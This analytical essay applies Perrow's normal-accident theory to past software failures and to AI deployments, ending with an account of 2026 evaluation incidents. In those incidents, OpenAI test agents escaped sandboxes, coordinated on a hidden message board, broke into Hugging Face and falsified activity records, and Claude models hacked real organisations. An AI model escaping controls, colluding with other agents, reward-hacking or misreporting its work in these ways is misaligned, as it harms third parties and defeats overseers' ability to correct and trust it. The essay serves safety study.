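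His opening illustration is the Patriot air defence battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. It could not store one tenth exactly in binary, and it lost about 0.000000095 of a second at every count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

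3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

Technical specialists knew about the problem and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run a battery that long without restarting it. Because people understood the cause and had a fix, Ding denies that the accident was "normal" in Perrow's sense. He also denies that a better culture or structure in the Army could have prevented it, and blames the distance between the Army's users and the software's makers.

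The first denial is convincing, but the second goes too far. Four days before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office warned crews that "very long" running times could cause errors, but didn't say how long that was. A sentence telling crews to restart the computer every few hours would probably have prevented the deaths. The people who knew the danger did not give the crews the detail they needed, which is an organizational failure by any ordinary definition.

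Ding tests his theory on four cases. He traces the history of each system and compares it with what the three theories predict, using declassified documents, an archive of discussions about computer risks, and interviews with people who built and tested the systems. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had blamed on complexity or poor training. The fourth case is a success, which he included because the Air Force had developed that software differently.

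| Case | What happened | Support for Ding's explanation | Other explanations and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | The cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending | Inexperienced crew; a captain who was chasing Iranian gunboats |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | They shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen | Trouble telling friend from foe had appeared in training exercises | Inexperienced crews with about a minute to decide |
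| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The destroyer hit a tanker, and ten sailors died | The Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts about the touch-screen controls | Tired, poorly trained crew in a crowded strait |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Planning software coped with the evacuation of more than 120,000 people | Developers fixed an outage within 12 hours with the users' help | One operation lasting 17 days, in which a software error would have done less harm |

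On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on similar ships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast each aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours. He also acknowledged that RCA's managers had valid objections, including crowded screens and a radar that measured height too imprecisely, so earlier consultation might have led to the same decision.

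The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. Officers usually staff such inquiries, and one specialist told Ding that these officers prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. This resembles the bias that Perrow's student found in shipping investigations.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 did not all have the same cause. Before a Patriot shot down the American F/A-18, radars working close together had produced false missile tracks, an unexpected interaction of the kind Perrow described. False tracks played no part in the loss of the British Tornado. In that case, testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected the software or covered the danger in the crews' training.

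Ding shows convincingly that procurement contributed to the accidents, but less convincingly that it was the decisive cause. Almost all American military software of the period came through a similar process, including the software on other Aegis ships that never shot down an airliner. Showing that the waterfall model raises the risk would require comparing accident rates for similar systems developed by different methods. His only comparison is Kabul, where the software was used to plan flights, a very different task from identifying targets in a minute.

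Ding's theory includes both organizational and structural causes. Poor communication between a contractor and an army is a failure of two organizations. But he attributes the waterfall model's survival to contractors who profit from it and use their close ties with politicians and officials to protect their programmes, which a single project manager could do little about.

An investigator applying Ding's theory to a machine-learned system would ask who helped decide what the system was for, and when its users could first report a problem. Companies often train general-purpose models before they know who the users will be, and a hospital or bank that buys access has usually had no say in the models' purpose. But these companies revise their products constantly, more like the Kabul software than the Patriot, so Ding's theory gives some reason to expect fewer accidents of this type. Quick revision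 helps only if the right information reaches the developers. Uber wrote its own driving software and employed the people who tested it on the road, with no contractor in between, and the software still made no allowance for the jaywalkers they saw.

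## Whether AI deployments are prone to system accidents

Better specifications, earlier consultation or a competent inspection would have prevented most of the software accidents described so far. Some writers on AI make the stronger claim that many AI deployments are interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that some will therefore have system accidents however carefully people specify and run them.

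### How the argument developed

The argument came to AI partly through weapons. In 2016 the American defence analyst Paul Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, with the Patriot shootings of 2003 among his examples. He also warned of a "flash war", in which competing military systems interact unexpectedly and escalate a conflict. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extended both ideas to AI in general. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at Copenhagen University, argued roughly as follows:

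1. The parts of an AI deployment can fail. Software has bugs, training data are biased, sensors break and attackers supply misleading inputs.
2. Nobody can fully inspect a machine-learned system or test it in every situation, so operators may not know which part has failed.
3. Many AI systems act faster than people can intervene, especially when they are connected to large networks or compete with other systems.
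4. The organizations that run them have goals besides safety, and competition pushes them to deploy systems with little testing.
5. Many AI applications are therefore at least somewhat prone to normal accidents, and perhaps more so than nuclear power or aviation.

Maas included the claim about competition, which Perrow's theory does not need, because competition removes two protections. One is the slowness of human institutions. A court takes time to act on a biased risk score, so people have a chance to notice the error. The other is a shared interest in safety, which encourages hospitals or transport companies to exchange lessons. Neither protection helps much on a battlefield. Maas also pointed out that operators may not recognize near-misses in an opaque system, so they may get few warnings before a serious accident.

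Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside brought Perrow's work into the debate about catastrophic risk in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats organizational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe. They argued that accidents are hard to avoid in complex systems even without malice or competition, and that AI developers should focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

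In the same year Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, an essay for computer scientists, placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems connected one model to another. They expected coupling to tighten and thought a normal accident would eventually happen. Their support for the general theory is partly mistaken, because they describe Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not count it as a system accident. They were right about the direction of AI, though. Companies now deploy AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, with little human direction at each step. Some systems combine several agents that pass work to one another.

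### One opaque part or many interacting ones

Bianchi and colleagues cited the size of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as part of their evidence of complexity. But a parameter is not a part in Perrow's sense, because it has no function of its own and engineers do not inspect it, repair it or install a backup for it. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs of parts could interact dangerously.

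Their machine translation example is better. Older translation software worked in steps, such as labelling each word as a noun or verb, translating it and adding the right ending. Engineers could check the result of each step before the next one began. A modern system does everything in one network, with no such intermediate results to check. By Perrow's list of features, the change has mixed effects. Fewer separate parts can interact, but the people running the system have less direct information about it and understand it less well.

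A model used alone is therefore closer to one opaque part than to a nuclear plant. If its wrong answer causes harm, the event is a component failure, and it might also be an epistemic accident if the developers had good reason to trust the model. A large network may well be a complex system in itself, with many learned processes that combine in ways nobody designed. But this matters less for prevention, because Perrow's remedy is to separate or simplify the interacting parts, and engineers cannot yet do this reliably inside a large model.

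The argument that AI is prone to system accidents is stronger for the whole deployment than for the model alone, because a deployment also includes instructions, databases, software tools, access rights, other models and people. An AI agent receives both its instructions and its data as text, so a web page that it reads for information can contain wording that changes what it does next, much as the damaged tanker's pump room let oil reach the engine room. Several deployments may also rely on the same model, so that one flaw affects them all. Maas recommended using a variety of AI designs to reduce such common-cause failures.

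Amazon described a small interaction of this sort when it replied to press reports about outages on its shopping site. An AI tool had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, but by its own account the tool turned the outdated page into a recommendation that the engineer trusted. Someone could have anticipated each weakness, and probably the combination too, so this is at most a mild example of what Perrow meant by a system accident.

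### When someone can still intervene

Maas supported the claim of tight coupling mainly with speed, but coupling depends on how long people have between an error and its harmful effect, and on whether they can reverse the effect. A program that translates a page in a second can be loosely coupled if the translation then waits days for a reader. The table shows both factors for some deployments.

| Deployment | Time to catch an error | Can people reverse the effect? | Coupling |
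|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score used in sentencing | Days or longer | Partly, on appeal | Loose |
| Translated post read by the police | Until officers act | They can release a suspect but not undo the arrest | Loose, if someone checks the original |
| Coding agent that proposes changes | Until a reviewer approves them | Usually | Loose |
| Coding agent that can change live systems | Seconds | Depends on the backups | Tight |
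| Self-driving car | About a second in Tempe | No | Tight |
| Trading programs in one market | Seconds or less | Exchanges can pause trading and cancel some trades | Tight, with some built-in slack |

Loose coupling doesn't prevent harm if nobody uses the time it allows. Bianchi and colleagues cite a case in which translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the arrest of an innocent man. The police could have had a person read the original post before arresting him.

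The table also shows that coupling depends heavily on how an organization uses a model. The same coding agent can be loosely or tightly coupled, depending on whether a person approves its changes. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that wherever a language model controls a car, a confirmation screen should require the driver's agreement before anything happens. Maas thought that AI was easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant, and recommended reducing its speed, autonomy or opacity where possible. This weakens the claim that system accidents are inevitable, because designers can usually require an agent to wait, whereas they cannot switch off the heat that remains in a reactor core after shutdown.

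Waiting for a person to check each action takes time, however. If an agent takes 3,000 actions a day and each check takes ten seconds, checking takes more than eight hours, so the agent saves little labour. At one second per action, checking takes only 50 minutes but is of very little use. Maas cited the Patriot crews of 2003 as an example of operators who nominally controlled an automated system but approved its recommendations out of habit. He warned that keeping a person in such a position may mainly provide someone to blame.

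Organizations can do better by asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money. But they must know in advance which actions are dangerous. In an interactively complex system, some actions that look harmless will be dangerous in combination, and this rule will miss them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow comes from financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares.

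The trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. A fund manager, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth more than $4 billion. The sequence was roughly this:

1. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager's program began selling. Its rule was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no regard to price or time.
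2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell by about 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings.
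5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the figures for the fall and for the 14 seconds of rapid trading. By those figures, about 135 contracts changed hands for each one the fast traders kept.

The selling rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 200,000, the program would sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund manager combined manual trading with programs that adjusted for price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000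 contracts. On 6 May, the first 75,000 took about 20 minutes.

The programs apparently did what their designers intended, so the crash is closer to the accident at Leveson's chemical reactor than to a system accident in Perrow's strict sense. It is still a good example of his theory in other respects. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the E-Mini futures between 2 and 3 p.m., and no firm could have tested its program against all the others.

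One safeguard, the exchange's five-second pause, seems to have helped. But Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the official finding that none of the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, triggered that day. Many trading firms also had automatic pauses, which protected each firm but removed buyers from a market already short of them when many firms paused at once.

People disputed the cause from the start. CME, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the big sale was legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale (reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Those percentages are less reassuring than they sound, because much of the volume was fast traders passing contracts to one another. According to the official report, high volume is not a reliable sign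 that a market has enough buyers and sellers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, in *Crash Cart*).

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but it is hard to say how much they mattered compared with a $4 billion sale. The crash therefore involved misuse as well as unintended behaviour, and it also had a structural cause, since each firm chose its speed and safeguards in response to its rivals.

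The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written, so this kind of accident does not require opaque machine learning. Scharre's flash war would be the military equivalent, except that no neutral body can pause the weapons of two rival states the way a single exchange could stop trading for everyone. Horowitz, Scharre and colleagues distinguish two kinds of escalation, either of which fast automated systems could produce. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, while in inadvertent escalation it deliberately does something without realizing that it has crossed the other side's limit.

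### How groups of AI agents fail

Some developers now build multi-agent systems, in which, for example, one AI agent writes code, another tests it and a third decides when the work is finished. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits Cemri and colleagues (2025) with the first large-scale study of how such systems fail. They analysed more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven popular software frameworks and counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups.

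| Group | Share of labelled failures | Examples, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent departs from the task's explicit instructions (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | About 32% | An agent proceeds despite an ambiguity instead of asking (6.8%); an agent drifts away from the task (7.4%) |
| Checking | About 24% | An agent approves a wrong result (9.1%); the system stops before finishing (6.2%) |

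The study suggests that connecting agents creates problems beyond the errors of each model. But its groups don't correspond neatly to causes. The study classes an agent's departure from clear instructions as a problem of system design, although one could equally blame the model. So the first row doesn't show that better design would have prevented 44 per cent of the failures.

The labelling has limits too. Three people independently labelled 15 runs and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but 15 runs are few for testing 14 categories, some of which are rare. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label runs at scale. There is reason for caution about this, because in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, three additional models disagreed about the detailed causes when they judged the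 same failures under the same definitions. However, those models saw only the final response and the correct answer, and a judge that reads the whole record has more information.

*MAESTRO* also found that faulty runs often finished without any hard error signal. Operators of such a system face a problem similar to the one at Three Mile Island, because the indicators look normal while something is wrong. This is better evidence that multi-agent systems are complex in Perrow's sense than the number of failures is.

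Other failures are ordinary faults. *MASLab* (2025) examined the errors of a framework called AgentVerse, which it ran with a fairly small model. Depending on the test, between 22 and 57 per cent of the failures were format errors, in which the model did not arrange its reply as the software required. Engineers can predict this problem and write code to catch it. The rest were wrong answers. (The percentages for one of the three tests add up to 102, so the lower figure may be slightly off.)

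*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to agents that diagnose problems. The percentages it reports for its own runs match the original ones, so they do not count as an independent replication. Its comparison of successful and failed runs is more informative, and it found that failures in checking strongly predicted that a run would fail. Gemini-3-Flash failed less often than the other two models tested, so part of the failure rate depends on the model and may fall as models improve.

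None of these studies measured how often one agent's error spreads through a system and causes serious harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closest, because it follows errors through several rounds of discussion and allows each failure to have several interacting causes. But it examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the agents caught an error and recovered, which one would need to know to compare these systems with Perrow's tightly coupled ones.

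Recovery matters because small error rates add up across agents. If ten agents work in sequence, each independently introduces an error 2 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, then about 18 per cent of runs will fail when no errors are corrected.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Ruined results |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1 − 0.98^10 | 18% |
| A checker after each agent catches 90% of errors | 1 − 0.998^10 | 2% |
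| The same checkers, but they can never see half of the errors | 1 − 0.989^10 | 10% |

In the last row, the checkers miss half of the errors and a tenth of the rest, so 55 per cent of errors get through. This could easily happen if the checkers are copies of the model that made the mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* summarizes research that found a similar weakness in systems where agents debate an answer. Pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, so adding agents does not necessarily add independent checks.

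*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also notes that a developer cannot tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 types of failure it is most likely to have. This lends some support to Perrow's claim that designers cannot anticipate every interaction, although here the types are known and only their likelihood is uncertain. The paper also cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or beats a group of agents at much lower cost. In those cases, companies could follow Perrow's advice and choose the simpler system without losing performance.

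### The Amazon outage of December 2025

Most of those measurements come from test tasks, where a failure results only in a wrong answer. A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, involved a system in actual use.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Employees also described a second incident with a different AI tool. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

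GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* calls the company's public rebuttal unusual. Amazon confirmed a disruption but attributed it to user error, a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access. It said the event had affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS, and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

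Both sides accept that the disruption happened and that an AI tool was involved. The claim that the agent decided to delete the environment rests on unnamed sources, and Amazon's post does not address it. The dispute is about which cause to name. Amazon is right that an agent without the access could not have deleted anything. But excessive access does no damage until someone or something uses it, and an ordinary program would not have deleted the environment to fix a problem unless a person had written that step. To call the agent's involvement a coincidence, one would have to show that an engineer with the same access would probably have done the same.

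This was probably not a system accident. Computer engineers know that excessive access is dangerous, and the agent's action alone was enough to cause the outage. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which adds slack where the coupling was tight. This change supports an organizational explanation, in which the danger lay in Amazon's procedures as well as in one engineer's mistake, although a company can reasonably improve its procedures after any error.

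### Whether ordinary safety practice is enough

The most prominent case against treating AI accidents as something new is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" in almost the opposite sense to Perrow, who meant that accidents were inherent in a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but remained under human control.

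They argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should bear the main responsibility for accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. They recommend established engineering methods, including monitoring, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, explains that they want to move attention from aligning models to making whole systems safe, and to treat AI safety like cybersecurity. They also object that alignment research assumes AI will act autonomously in high-stakes settings, which is not how people run safety-critical systems in practice. Dobbe gives them some support by pointing out that system safety engineers have dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades.

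Several of the cases fit this view. Amazon added a familiar safeguard after its outage, a five-second pause helped end the flash crash, and a few lines of code can catch most format errors. None of these remedies required understanding the inside of a neural network. If most AI accidents are like these, Hopkins's criticism that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents applies to AI too.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual spread that it is continuous with earlier technologies. A technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. The objection is logically sound, but it concerns the essay's general outlook more than accidents, since fail-safes could work on an unprecedented technology and ordinary technologies can be very dangerous.

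A more direct reply is Perrow's point that safeguards are themselves parts of the system. Maas extended this point to automatic fail-safes and monitoring software, and the trading firms' private pauses on 6 May 2010 are an example. But the exchange's pause worked that afternoon, so Perrow's point is a reason to test safeguards together and does not show that they make matters worse overall.

Circuit breakers also need something to measure. An exchange can watch prices, and a company can count how many files an agent deletes in a minute. *MAESTRO*'s finding that faulty runs often produce no error signal is a serious problem, because a breaker cannot respond to a failure that looks like success. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a person should then check the result, but this brings back the problem of waiting. The disagreement is partly about how many high-stakes tasks people will hand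 over without such checks. Their observation that people do not run safety-critical systems this way describes past practice, and AWS was presumably an experienced operator when its engineers let an agent alter a live service.

Effective methods help only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to compensate where companies neglect them, but Arizona's rules did not do so in Uber's case.

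## The AI laboratory incidents of 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models should find such methods easier to apply than anyone else, yet in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company took a week to find out. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests.

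At both companies, the agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Companies run these tests before releasing a model to learn which safeguards it needs. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep it away from real systems. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tasks without some of the safeguards in its public products.

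### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of events inside the company. Agents in training and testing shared an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, some agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach began leaving notes for one another on this service. The notes grew into an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet without permission.

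| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Post notes and reach the internet | An internal team sees both happening |
| 26–27 June | Take administrator control of the package service | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overload the service until it fails | Responders find evidence of the takeover and shut the service down |
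| 5–6 July | | Staff rebuild the service and close the weakness they know about |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations restart |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect it |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
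| 19–20 July | Take over more of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raises an alert; staff stop the evaluations and connect them to Hugging Face |

Each time, agents got past the controls by finding weaknesses in the software around the sandbox. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with this kind of test.

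The responders on 27 June recognized that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Two groups of employees had seen it by then, but neither group's knowledge reached the people deciding whether to restart, which fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy.

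OpenAI gave no reason for the advice to let the June run continue. Staff may have misjudged the danger or valued the results, or they may have noticed nothing unusual, since an agent that launches attacks during a hacking test can appear to be doing its job. Each possibility would call for a different remedy.

After the outage, staff treated the problem as a break-in through a software weakness. They fixed the weakness, revoked the agents' credentials and notified JFrog, the company that makes the package software. These steps were sensible, but they did not address why the agents had been looking for a way out. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet by another route. American officials had responded to NORAD's false alarms in much the same way.

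OpenAI's discovery of the attack also depended partly on luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff connected the two incidents the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating the break-in.

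OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have" instead, which admits a mistake. In the summary, OpenAI also wrote that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs contributed to the incident.

OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI calculated that the extended system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received the alert of 27 June and decided to carry on, so a new rule may matter more than the monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June someone had to make the case for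 stopping.

### What the models had learned in training

The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents. Such models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A model can earn the reward in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

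After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

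During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced these behaviors. It found them with monitoring tools it had improved after learning what to look for, so they would have been harder to see at the time.

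The choice of tasks made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Any one unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any one of the others:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, as ExploitGym's creators had suspected. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its customers' agents can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board.

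In its most informative test, OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This preliminary result suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the conditions under which OpenAI ran the models.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 records of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

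They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and that about 700 of those users had joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then took part to help the group. OpenAI's summary also quotes agents that refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

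METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the secret data for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not even help them cheat. Press coverage and parts of OpenAI's own report had described the agents as looking for the test answers.

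Agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. The investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the records, always in small tests. Redwood researcher Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The investigation's limits affect how the incident can be classified. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although METR stated that it had disclosed any important omissions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how OpenAI had responded. The account of the late-May sighting, the June advice and the July restart therefore relies solely on OpenAI's statements. METR also used one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to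 analyse most of the records, and could not rule out that the model had presented some of them misleadingly.

### Anthropic's three incidents

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model broke into a real organization. Four of the six came from a single test scenario. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified every case by the next day.

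All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic with evaluations. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic also had not limited where the models could search for the secret data.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
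|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognized in each run that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package on a public registry; 15 real systems ran it | Considered that the registry might be real, then decided that the environment was staged |
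| An internal research model | Failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

One reason Mythos 5 gave for thinking its surroundings were staged was that the computer's clock showed 2026. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the incidents either.

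Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software and instructions that surround a model. Much of the evidence fits this description. Anthropic had given its models false information about their situation, and unlike OpenAI's models, they didn't have to defeat any barrier. In Leveson's terms, Anthropic's AIs had the wrong model of the process they were controlling.

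The label fits the Opus 4.7 runs least well. Anthropic wrote that when a model recognized a real system and kept going, the model assumed the system was part of the exercise. Yet Anthropic reported this reasoning in only two of the four runs. It also considered that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, given how far it went to publish the package.

"Operational failure" also covers several human decisions. By Anthropic's account, someone could have tested the internet connection before the evaluations began, watched the logs as the tests ran or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. An accident caused by a false belief that a simple check would have corrected is not an epistemic accident in Downer's sense. The misunderstanding with Irregular resembles the one behind the loss of the Milstar satellite.

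### Competing labels

People have since described these events in at least six ways. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, soon called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, in a post reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but now thinks that models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning strategies their developers did not want.

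Outsiders added labels that suggest different remedies. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a commentary from an American think tank, applied Perrow's term on 17 August. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, compared the agents to a faulty product at a hearing on 30 September.

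| Label | Used by | What went wrong, on this view | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | OpenAI, in July | Software around the sandbox had weaknesses | Repairs and stronger barriers |
| Model misalignment | OpenAI, from August | Models had learned to cheat and never give up | Different training |
| Failure of incident response | OpenAI, as a contributing cause | Staff saw warning signs and did not act on them | Rules on who must stop a test, and when |
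| Harness and operational failure | Anthropic, about its own cases | Models had false instructions and an open connection | Checks on test environments and contractors |
| Faulty product | Hawley | A company built something dangerous | Legal liability |
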